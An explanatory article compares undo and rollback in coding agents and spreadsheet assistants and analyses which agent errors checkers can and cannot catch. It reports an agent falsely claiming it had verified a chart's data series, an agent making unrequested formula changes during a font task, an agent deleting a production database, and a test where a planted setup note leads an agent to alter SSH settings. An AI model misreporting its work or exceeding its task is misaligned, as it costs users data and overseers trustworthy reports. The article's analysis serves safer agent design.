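Coding agents work directly in a user's project folder, and most now have some form of undo. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each prompt and keeps the earlier version of any file its editing tools change. The user can type `/rewind`, choose an earlier prompt, and restore the files, the conversation or both. In Anthropic's example, the first prompt restructures a file and the second adds tests. Rewinding to the second prompt removes the tests and keeps the new structure.

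The editing tools are also where the protection stops. Suppose a folder holds the team's expenses in a text file, `expenses.csv`, and the report in a workbook. The user asks Claude Code to move the laptop to Equipment everywhere, sees a mistake and rewinds:

| What the agent changed | How it made the change | After the rewind |
|---|---|---|
| `expenses.csv` | Editing tool | Back to the earlier version |
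| A settings file that is a link to a shared folder | Editing tool | Unchanged by the rewind, with a warning |
| The workbook | Python script, run by a shell command | Still has the new figures |
| The ledger database | Query, run by a shell command | Still has the new balances |
| E-mail to the budget holder | Mail tool | Still sent |

The text file, the workbook and the ledger at least agreed before the rewind. Afterwards, the text file lists the laptop under Travel, while the other two list it under Equipment. A partial rollback can therefore create an inconsistency that the agent's mistake had not caused.

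The gap is particularly bad for workbooks. An agent can't edit an .xlsx file as text, so it normally runs a script instead, and Claude Code's checkpoints therefore miss most of its spreadsheet edits. Rewinding can still undo a shell command's changes if an editing tool changed the same file first, because it restores the earlier copy of the whole file.

According to Anthropic, a rewind also skips linked files, such as the settings file in the table, and usually doesn't restore edits by subagents, the helper agents to which Claude Code hands parts of a job. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. In the earlier example of a hotel bill that an agent altered on 2 March, the accountant might still have found the copy on 31 March, but not on 3 April. Anthropic recommends Git for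 permanent history, but Git can't undo database changes or sent e-mails either.

### Cursor and Gemini CLI

Cursor creates checkpoints before the agent makes "significant changes" and saves the state of all modified files. The user can preview a checkpoint before restoring it. Cursor doesn't state whether checkpoints include files modified by shell commands, but its help page *Agent mode* (24 August) promises that a restore will roll back all changes the agent made after the chosen point, which would seem to include them. But a restore doesn't fully cover changes made by subagents. Cursor's support staff confirmed this in the forum thread *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* and suggested using Git to undo those changes.

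Cursor's cloud agents, which work on a remote machine, have no restore button. A support reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option* describes this as intentional, because the changes are not in the user's local folder. That is reasonable as long as someone reviews the changes before bringing them into the folder.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, has two undo commands that cover different changes. One of them, `/rewind`, can revert changes made by the agent's editing tools, but not manual edits or changes made through shell commands, according to Google's *Rewind*. Google also warns that a user who reverts only the files may have to tell the model, because its context still describes the newer versions.

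The other command, `/restore`, is much broader. Google's *Checkpointing* explains that Gemini CLI copies the state of all project files into a separate Git repository whenever the user approves a file edit. `/restore` returns the whole project to that state, so it also reverses any changes that shell commands made to those files since the copy. It then offers the original edit again, which the user can run, modify or ignore. If the agent only runs shell commands and never uses an editing tool, there may be no copy from before those commands ran. The feature is off by default, so many users probably don't have it when they need it.

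Cursor and Gemini CLI store their snapshots on the user's machine, so an agent that can run any shell command there could delete them along with the project.

Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to free users and to subscribers of its Pro and Ultra plans on 18 June 2026, according to its *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Companies with a licence and users with a paid API key keep their access. Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) directs everyone else to Antigravity CLI, which it says won't have all the same features at first. It lists four features that carry over, and neither of Gemini CLI's undo commands is among them. Antigravity CLI may still have an undo, but anyone who has moved should test it before relying on it.

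### Replit and Codex

Replit hosts whole projects online, so its checkpoints can include more. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint includes project files, installed packages, settings, the conversation and the database contents. A rollback returns all project files to their saved state, so it should also undo changes made to them through the shell. A user who rolls back too far can roll forward again.

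A Replit rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user ticks a box, although Replit tells users that they "never have to worry about losing" their work. Ticking the box restores only the development database, the copy used for building and testing. The production database, which holds customers' data, requires a separate point-in-time restore. This default is probably right, since an automatic restore of production would erase real orders. But the restored code can then fail to match the database. If the agent has renamed a column since the point being restored, for example, the program will fail.

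The agent also decides when to make a checkpoint, for example after it finishes a feature or before it attempts a difficult repair. If it makes ten good edits and one bad edit between two checkpoints, rolling back to the earlier checkpoint removes all eleven. A rollback also removes collaborators' later edits, so Replit advises telling them about it.

The review pane in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works only in a Git repository, according to OpenAI's *Review*. It shows every uncommitted change, including the user's own, except those in files the user has told Git to ignore. It can also show only the changes from the agent's latest turn. Because Git compares the files themselves, the pane shows changes made by shell commands as well as by editing tools. OpenAI says that users of the Codex app can revert a whole file or a single chunk of changes. If the user has uncommitted edits in the same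 file, reverting one chunk is safer, because reverting the whole file would discard those edits too.

Codex focuses more on containing changes. On the user's machine, it runs in a sandbox that limits changes outside the project folder. It can also work in a separate Git working tree or on a copy of the repository in the cloud. Edits to the cloud copy reach the user's folder only if the user brings them in. This seems a better guarantee than a checkpoint, which helps only if it recorded the right files, but it doesn't protect a live database that the agent can reach from the cloud.

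OpenAI's *Codex Manual* advises users not to let two sessions modify the same files. It also recommends asking Codex to run tests and to review its own changes with the `/review` command. Both checks are useful, but the user has to ask for them or put them in the project's standing instructions.

### A conflict in GitHub's documentation

It can be unclear whether a rollback undoes changes made by shell commands, even when a product's maker describes the feature in detail. GitHub, for example, gives contradictory descriptions of rewinding a session in Copilot CLI, its command-line agent. It writes that a rewind restores only the files Copilot changed and leaves the user's later edits in place, but warns on the same page that a rewind restores the entire workspace, undoing manual edits and changes made by shell commands and deleting any new files.

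The warning is probably left over from an older version, because the rest of the page consistently describes the narrower method and mentions sessions that began before file tracking existed. If so, Copilot CLI restores a file only if its contents still match what Copilot last wrote. This is the safe reversal that preserved colleagues' work in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. However, Copilot CLI doesn't record changes to files over 10 megabytes, and if more than 500 files change in one turn, it records none of the changes. An agent that reformats an entire project could easily exceed the 500-file limit.

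A user who could lose unsaved work can test which description is right in a few minutes. In a throwaway folder, the user has the agent change one file with its editing tool and another with a shell command, edits a third by hand, then rewinds and checks which files were restored.

Cline, another coding agent, avoids the gap for shell commands by taking a snapshot of the project files every time it runs a command or edits a file. Cline's *Checkpoints* concludes that users can let the agent move fast instead of carefully reviewing each change, because the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero". That is true only of mistakes in project files. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database with one request to the hosting company, and a snapshot of the project folder would not have restored it.

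### Spreadsheet assistants

Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot can work in a user's open Excel workbook, and Gemini does the same in Google Sheets. Recovering from damage found later depends mostly on the version histories of Excel and Google Sheets. These histories include changes from any source, so the gap for shell commands doesn't arise as long as every change goes to the same online file.

However, neither program is guaranteed to have saved a version just before a request to the assistant. Restoring an old version also removes colleagues' later edits, so it is safer to open that version as a copy and use it to replace only the damaged cells.

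Both programs let several people edit at once. If two of them change the same cell, the later change wins, so an assistant working from outdated values can still cause a lost update.

Excel's built-in error checking normally puts a small green triangle on a formula that leaves out an adjacent number, so it would mark the expense total that skipped the monitor. But the mark doesn't block the edit, and it is easy to overlook in a large workbook. Excel also can't detect that an assistant has changed the wrong cell.

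### The products compared

In the table, "the developer's undo" means compensation code that the developer has to write.

| Product | What it records | What the user can undo | Changes by shell commands or other programs | External effects | Concurrent edits | Built-in checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate, Temporal, DBOS | Completed steps and their results | Steps that have the developer's undo | Only through the developer's undo | Only through the developer's undo | Left to the tools | Errors and timeouts, but not whether a result is right |
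| LangGraph | The agent's state after each step | The agent's state | Only through the developer's undo | Only through the developer's undo | Left to the tools | Whatever the developer adds |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The conversation, if the developer turns this on | Nothing outside the conversation | Not covered | Not undone | Left to the tools | Guardrails written by the developer |
| Claude Code | Files changed by its editing tools | Those changes, back to a chosen prompt | Not covered, except in files that an editing tool also changed | Not undone | A restore may remove later edits to the same file | Permission prompts or a classifier for commands |
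| Codex | Uncommitted changes, through Git | One chunk or one file | Covered, except in files that Git ignores | Not undone | Separate working trees | Sandbox; tests and review on request |
| Cursor | Modified files, before significant changes | All recorded files, back to a checkpoint | Not stated | Not undone | Not stated | View of the changes; optional automatic review |
| Gemini CLI, `/rewind` | Changes by its editing tools | Those changes, back to a chosen message | Not covered | Not undone | Leaves manual edits alone | Approval of file edits |
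| Gemini CLI, `/restore` (off by default) | All project files, before an approved edit | The whole project | Covered if made after a checkpoint | Not undone | Removes everyone's later edits | Approval of file edits |
| Replit | Project files, packages, conversation and database | The whole project; the development database if selected | Covered within the project | Not undone | Removes everyone's later edits | Testing before some checkpoints |
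| Assistants in Excel and Google Sheets | Versions of the online workbook | The whole workbook | Covered in the online file | Not undone | The last change to a cell wins | Warnings about some formulas |

Of these products, only the workflow engines can offset an external effect, and only if a developer writes a compensation for it. Replit is the only coding agent in the table whose rollback can include a database. No single product in the table is enough for someone who wants an agent to correct a ledger, a workbook and a budget holder's information in one job. They would have to combine a database transaction or branch, a saved copy of the workbook and an outbox for the e-mail.

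### Rollback in research on agents

Researchers also seem to have paid less attention to undoing changes than to storing information. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on information kept from earlier sessions, such as memories, permissions and unfinished tasks. It reports that these works pay more attention to storing and retrieving this information than to governing it, repairing it or giving it up, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability".

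The survey covers publications, mostly from 2023 to 2026, not products. The 435 works also include benchmarks, failure studies and older theoretical work. Many of these had no reason to contain a rollback mechanism, so the finding doesn't show how many working agents can undo a change. Ding and colleagues describe the collection as a map of a chosen area, not a complete census.

Their idea of rollback also extends beyond the file to whatever the agent has derived from a bad record and the decisions it has made as a result. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes from one correction that all laptops belong under Furniture, and saves this as a lesson. Restoring the workbook would repair the figures, but the lesson would remain and the agent could make the same mistake next month. Replit's checkpoints include the agent's memory of the project, so a rollback there might remove the lesson too. An Excel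 version history contains only the workbook, so the user would have to find the lesson and delete it.

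## Which guarantees are achievable, and which errors pass every check?

A company that combines transactions, staging and an outbox can guarantee a lot about how an agent's changes take effect, but much less about whether those changes are correct. The table gives the strongest guarantee available for each kind of artifact.

| What the agent changes | Strongest guarantee | What can still go wrong |
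|---|---|---|
| A local file | The file contains the complete old version or the complete new one, and the company can restore the old one exactly | Somebody copies or uses the new version before the restore |
| A workbook | The same, and the new version replaces the old one only after a recalculated copy passes every declared check | The edit is wrong but breaks no declared rule |
| One database | All changes commit or none do, other transactions can't interfere, committed changes survive a crash, and every declared rule holds | The same, and other programs may act on the data after the commit |
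| Several services | If every service can prepare a change and wait, all of them commit or none do. Otherwise, the system completes each step, offsets it or reports it as unresolved | Outsiders react to a step before the system offsets it |
| A sent message | The message stays unsent if the job aborts or fails its checks | Anything that happens once it has gone out |

The guarantee for a workbook applies to a saved file, not to one that people and an assistant are editing together online.

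### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees assume that every change goes through the controlled path. If an agent has a staged mail tool but can also send mail from a shell command, an abort cancels any staged message but not one already sent from the shell. The system's log may not list the sent message.

Somebody also has to describe each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues tested faulty descriptions in Atomix, assigning the wrong class of effect let 17 irreversible effects escape in 200 trials. Leaving out a compensation let 35 escape, although Atomix raised an alert. Resource names can also cause errors, because two paths can lead to the same file. The software missed 12 of 28 conflicts when it compared names as plain text, but none after it converted them to a standard form.

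Atomix also depends on the program that runs the agents to report their progress correctly. When the program reported earlier work as finished before it was, Atomix committed jobs in the wrong order in all 200 trials. When the program never reported progress, Atomix blocked all 200 jobs. A company should prefer settings that fail by blocking, because people are more likely to notice a stuck job than a wrong commit.

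The hardest assumption to meet is that the rules are complete. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) studies one reason. A written rule usually contains several conditions, and for each one somebody has to decide whether a program can check it or a model has to judge it. Suppose a rule requires staff to disclose any material conflict of interest. A program can check that a disclosure mentions a conflict, but not that it covers the material ones. If the program is used to check materiality anyway, every disclosure that mentions any conflict passes.

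Language models make this decision unreliably, and different models tend to err in opposite directions. The models that miss the fewest violations also cost the most to run, because they send more conditions to a judge. Models are more likely to make a mistake on rules with more conditions. If a model sorts each condition correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all the conditions of a ten-condition rule right only about 60 percent of the time.

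Finally, the agent must not be able to change or delete the snapshots. If it can, the checks before a commit still work, but an error found later may be permanent. A missing snapshot can go unnoticed until somebody needs it, so it is worth restoring a snapshot to a separate copy now and then to confirm that it works.

### Why no checker can catch everything

Even if all the other assumptions hold, a checker can evaluate only what it has access to. *Cordon* formalizes this by defining a history, H, as everything that happens during a job, and π_M(H) as the part of H that a checker M can access. For this argument, it helps to include the user's intention and any source documents in H.

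Suppose H is a bad history, H′ is a good one, and the checker receives the same information about both. The proof that it can't tell them apart takes two lines:

1. The checker's verdict depends only on what it receives, so its verdict on H is f(π_M(H)) for some function f.
2. If π_M(H) = π_M(H′), then f(π_M(H)) = f(π_M(H′)), so the checker accepts both histories or rejects both.

If a good history and a bad one give a checker the same input, and it returns the same verdict for both, one verdict must be wrong. A language model may give different verdicts on the same input, but its probability of accepting is the same for both histories. If it accepts the good one 95 percent of the time, it also accepts the bad one 95 percent of the time. Making it stricter would reduce missed errors only by adding false alarms.

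The swapped digits that passed all five checks on the ledger are an example:

| | Good history | Bad history |
|---|---|---|
| Amount on the invoice | 2,100 | 1,200 |
| Amount the agent moves | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Travel and Equipment afterwards | 5,900 and 7,100 | 5,900 and 7,100 |
| Result of the five checks | pass | pass |

The two histories differ only in the invoice, which none of the five checks reads. A checker that reads the invoice can catch the mistake. But if the supplier typed the wrong amount on the invoice, that checker will miss the error, and catching it requires the original order. Whether an error can be detected therefore depends on what information the checker has.

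In one of the test jobs for *Cordon*, an agent investigating a fault in an online checkout reads a setup note and runs a helper command that looks routine. The command adds data to the settings for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. A check on the tool call can use only the note and the command's name. Cordon has more information because it runs the command on a private copy, where it finds the changed settings file and blocks the change.

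The two-line argument sets a limit that even a perfect checker can't exceed. Real checkers do worse because they don't always use the information they have well. People approve dangerous commands printed in front of them, and models overlook bugs in code they have just read.

### The oracle problem and the end-to-end argument

Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. A test oracle is whatever decides if a program's output is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The function correctly returns "false" for 1900, but a tester can confirm this only by knowing from another source that 1900 was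 not a leap year.

Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models write oracles or act as them. They sorted the oracles by what somebody would point to when defending a verdict: a written specification, an earlier version, a separate program, a person's criteria or only the model's own knowledge. In slightly more than half of the studies, the oracles reached their verdicts without a specification. Mughal and Bilal did not measure which sources lead to fewer errors, but it is useful to ask how the verdict of any check on an agent could be defended. For example, a match with the invoice is a much better defence of an amount than the model's opinion that it looked reasonable.

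An argument from network design helps to decide where such a check belongs. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a network at MIT that passed data through several computers called gateways and verified a checksum, a short code computed from the data, on every hop. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Programmers assumed the network was reliable and repeatedly sent an operating system's source files through it. Some files were corrupted, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

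Saltzer and colleagues conclude that only the programs at the two ends can fully guarantee a correct file transfer. The receiving program should read the finished file back from its disk, compute a checksum and compare it with the original file's checksum. This catches damage from any step in between, including steps nobody suspected.

An agent's job also passes through several systems, each with its own check. The database confirms the transaction, the workbook recalculates without errors and the mail server accepts the message. All of these checks can pass even if the saved ledger doesn't match the invoice, because none of them compares the two. An end-to-end check would read the ledger back after the commit and compare it with the invoice.

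Saltzer and colleagues still consider lower-level checks useful because they make retries less frequent. Likewise, a database constraint that rejects a negative balance keeps an agent from finishing a job that would fail the final check. Transactions and snapshots also make a failed final check much easier to recover from, since the company can return to the earlier state.

The comparison with file transfer is limited because an edited workbook is supposed to differ from the original. A correctly transferred file is identical to the original, so a checksum catches nearly every error. In an edited workbook, only the cells that should stay the same can be checked against the original, using a frame condition that requires them to be unchanged. The changed cells have to be checked against something else, and they contain most of the errors that pass every check.

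### A plausible wrong value

The failure cases in *SpreadsheetBench 2* show what such errors look like. All of them come from Claude Opus 4.6.

In one case, the agent had to add a debt-to-equity ratio to a financial model of Procter & Gamble. The row below already had a formula for debt as a share of total capital, which added short-term and long-term borrowings. The agent copied that sum into the new ratio, but the experts' version counts only long-term borrowings:

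| | Formula | Value in one of the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `=(F95+F90)/F103` | 0.4591 |
| Experts | `=F90/F103` | 0.2265 |

(The formulas are from the first column of the row and the values from a later one.)

The agent's ratio is about twice what it should be, but the formula is valid and either number would be unremarkable for a large company. A reviewer with general knowledge of finance might well approve it, because some analysts include short-term borrowings in debt. Catching the error requires knowing how this model defines debt.

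Wrong values are much easier to catch when a program can recalculate them. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested this on 120 new agent runs, using checks fixed beforehand. The checks caught all 36 arithmetic errors and raised no false alarms in 64 correct runs. But recalculating a sum doesn't show whether the numbers in it are real, and the checks caught only 4 of 8 errors in which the agent had made something up.

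### The wrong target

An agent can also make the right change in the wrong place. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this with 640 code edits in 224 files. When the lines had shifted by one, edits that identified their target by line number corrupted 99.1 percent of the files. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7 percent of the time. Neither kind raised an error. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed visibly, so the agent can try again.

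Software can catch this error by checking the old content before it applies an edit. An agent changing the hotel bill in cell B4 should have to state that it expects to find 450 there. If somebody has inserted a row, B4 contains a different amount and the software can reject the edit. This check doesn't help when two entries look the same. If the ledger lists two laptops at 1,200 euros each, only something like an invoice number shows which one the user meant.

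### A misread instruction

Another *SpreadsheetBench 2* task required the agent to correct font colours in a 13-sheet valuation of the software company Atlassian, where typed-in numbers should be blue, formulas black and links to other sheets green. The agent noted this convention correctly but then drifted into a general audit and made 13 changes, most of them to formulas it hadn't been asked to change. It got none of the target cells right. In cell C90, it should only have turned the font blue, but it changed the value from −0.3 to 0.3.

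The value 0.3 looks normal, and a check for formula errors would pass it. The check lacks information about what kind of change the user wanted. If the edit contract allows only formatting changes, a program can reject any edit that alters a value or a formula.

Other instructions have more than one reasonable meaning. Suppose a user asks an agent to round all amounts to whole euros, and a train ticket cost 300.40. The agent could change how the cell displays the number or replace the number itself. The cell shows 300 either way, so a check of what it shows would pass even if the agent chose the meaning the user didn't intend.

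*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends tests that separate plausible but incompatible readings of a requirement. Here, the agent could ask the user whether the total should still include the cents, which would be more useful than running many tests that pass under both readings.

### An omitted change

In a third case, the agent had to find and repair double counting in a 13-sheet model of Monro, a chain of car repair shops. It correctly identified three errors but repaired only two. In the unrepaired one, two balance sheet lines used the same cells, so the same lease debt appeared twice. The agent had grouped this error with some less certain problems and repaired none of them. One affected cell shows 1,259.34 instead of 1,094.14.

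Frame conditions don't catch omissions, so catching this one requires a list of the changes the job needs. Here the agent's own notes contained such a list, and a program could have compared the errors the agent had found with the cells it had edited. If an agent never notices an error, someone else has to supply the list.

Model reviewers also struggle to find omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could find planted flaws in chains of reasoning, and missing steps were the hardest to detect. The reviewers found 31 percent of them with a general prompt and 79 percent with a prompt that listed the types of error to look for, with a false alarm rate of about 20 percent in both cases. A prompt aimed only at omissions raised detection to 90 percent, but the reviewers then wrongly flagged half of the sound chains. Missing steps in an argument differ from missing edits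 in a workbook, but telling a reviewer what kinds of omission to look for still seems sensible.

### An error shared by the editor and the checker

A model that checks an agent's work adds little protection if it makes the same mistake as the agent. Suppose the agent reads 1,200 as 1,260 on a blurred scan of an invoice. A checker that uses the same model and reads the same scan may well confirm the wrong amount.

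*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models checking answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even though they weren't told which model had written each answer. The comparison adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. A checker from another company should therefore help, but its errors won't be fully independent of those made by the model it checks.

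When a checker makes the same mistakes as the agent, many more errors can go undetected. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2 percent of its edits and a checker misses 10 percent of mistakes. If the misses are independent of the type of mistake, 0.2 percent of edits contain an undetected error. If the checker instead shares a quarter of the agent's mistakes, and misses all of those and 10 percent of the rest, the figure rises to 0.65 percent. Checking against a source that neither model has used, such as the bank's record of the payment, would reveal the misread amount.

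Sometimes an agent checks its own work and ignores the result. In another *SpreadsheetBench 2* case, the agent built a chart and tried three times to verify it, but no attempt confirmed that the chart was right, and one search of the file found no matching chart data. The agent still reported that it had confirmed all four data series in the file. The chart met only 3 of 23 criteria. A program that accepted the work only after a positive test result would have rejected the chart.

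### Damage already in the snapshot

When an agent starts a job, the system normally treats the current state as correct. Suppose an agent wrongly changed a hotel bill from 450 to 540 euros in an earlier job and nobody noticed. The next job's snapshot then contains 540, and a rollback restores it. An agent that corrected the bill without being asked would also fail the frame condition check.

Mughal and Bilal describe the same weakness in tests that a model derives from existing code. Such tests catch later changes in the program's behaviour but miss any bug that was already there. Comparing the amount with the hotel's invoice or an older snapshot would reveal the change.

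### Effects outside the boundary

Suppose an agent enters another company's bank details for a supplier. That night, a separate program uses them to pay an invoice. In the morning somebody notices the mistake and restores the old details. A comparison with the snapshot then shows no differences, although the money has gone to the wrong account.

The bank's records would expose the payment. A log of which programs had read the new details would also help by showing where to look. Atomix has a related gap, since Mohammadi and colleagues exclude from its guarantee any effect that a service makes final before Atomix has recorded it.

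### How small error rates add up

Even a low rate of undetected errors matters when an agent makes many edits. If each edit has a probability p of containing an undetected error, independently of the others, the probability of at least one in n edits is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent makes mistakes in 5 percent of its edits and the checks catch four out of five of them, 1 percent of its edits contain an undetected mistake. Assuming these mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one in 100 edits is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

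| Undetected errors | After 10 edits | After 100 edits | After 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 edit in 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 edit in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 edit in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real errors are not independent. In the round-trip experiment by Laban and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a critical failure in 13.7 percent of first round trips. If every later round trip had carried the same independent risk, about 77 percent of runs would have had at least one critical failure within ten round trips, but only 49.7 percent did. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation gives 49 percent, compared with an actual 38.1 percent. This is probably because some documents and edits are much harder than others, so the failures concentrate in the same runs.

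Clustering lowers the chance that a workbook has any errors, but not the average number of errors. Suppose errors always come in groups of five, because one misunderstanding spoils five edits in a row. With the same 1 percent rate, the chance of at least one error in 100 edits falls from 63 to about 18 percent. The average is still one bad edit per hundred, so fewer workbooks are damaged, but the damaged ones contain more errors on average.

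Regularly comparing records with an outside source limits the build-up of errors. A company that checks its ledger against the bank statement every week will still get errors, but those the statement can reveal will last days instead of months.

### Do better models make these checks unnecessary?

Models are improving quickly, which is a serious objection. OpenAI's scores in the round-trip test rose nearly fivefold in 16 months. Stronger models also recover better from their own mistakes. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*'s financial modelling tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and the weaker MiniMax M2.5 each fixed at least one error in about half of the tasks where they made any, but Claude finished 45 percent of those tasks correctly and MiniMax only 9 percent.

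A better agent may also look for more information without being told to, by opening the invoice, checking the bank statement or asking the user what "round" means. The two-line argument doesn't rule this out, because the agent is now checking with more of the history. If such habits reduced undetected errors to one in 10,000 edits, a small firm that makes 100 edits a month would have about one a decade.

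The errors that stronger models still make may be harder to find. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their wrong answers easy to reject. Stronger models made fewer such errors, so their wrong answers were harder to detect. In *Back to the Future* (2026), a benchmark for building spreadsheets, only 3 to 5 percent of the strongest models' tool calls failed. The failure rate had almost no correlation with workbook quality (−0.11), so a session without error messages is weak evidence of a good result.

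People will probably also give better agents more work. If the error rate falls to a tenth but the number of edits grows tenfold, the chance of at least one undetected error stays at about 63 percent.

Better models should help most with wrong targets, omissions and misread instructions, where the agent often has the information it needs but uses it badly. They help least when the information is missing, as with an error on the invoice itself or a payment that another program made overnight. As models improve, it makes sense to drop routine approvals before dropping comparisons with invoices and bank statements. A program can do most of those comparisons with little compute, and they still work when the agent and its checker make the same mistake.
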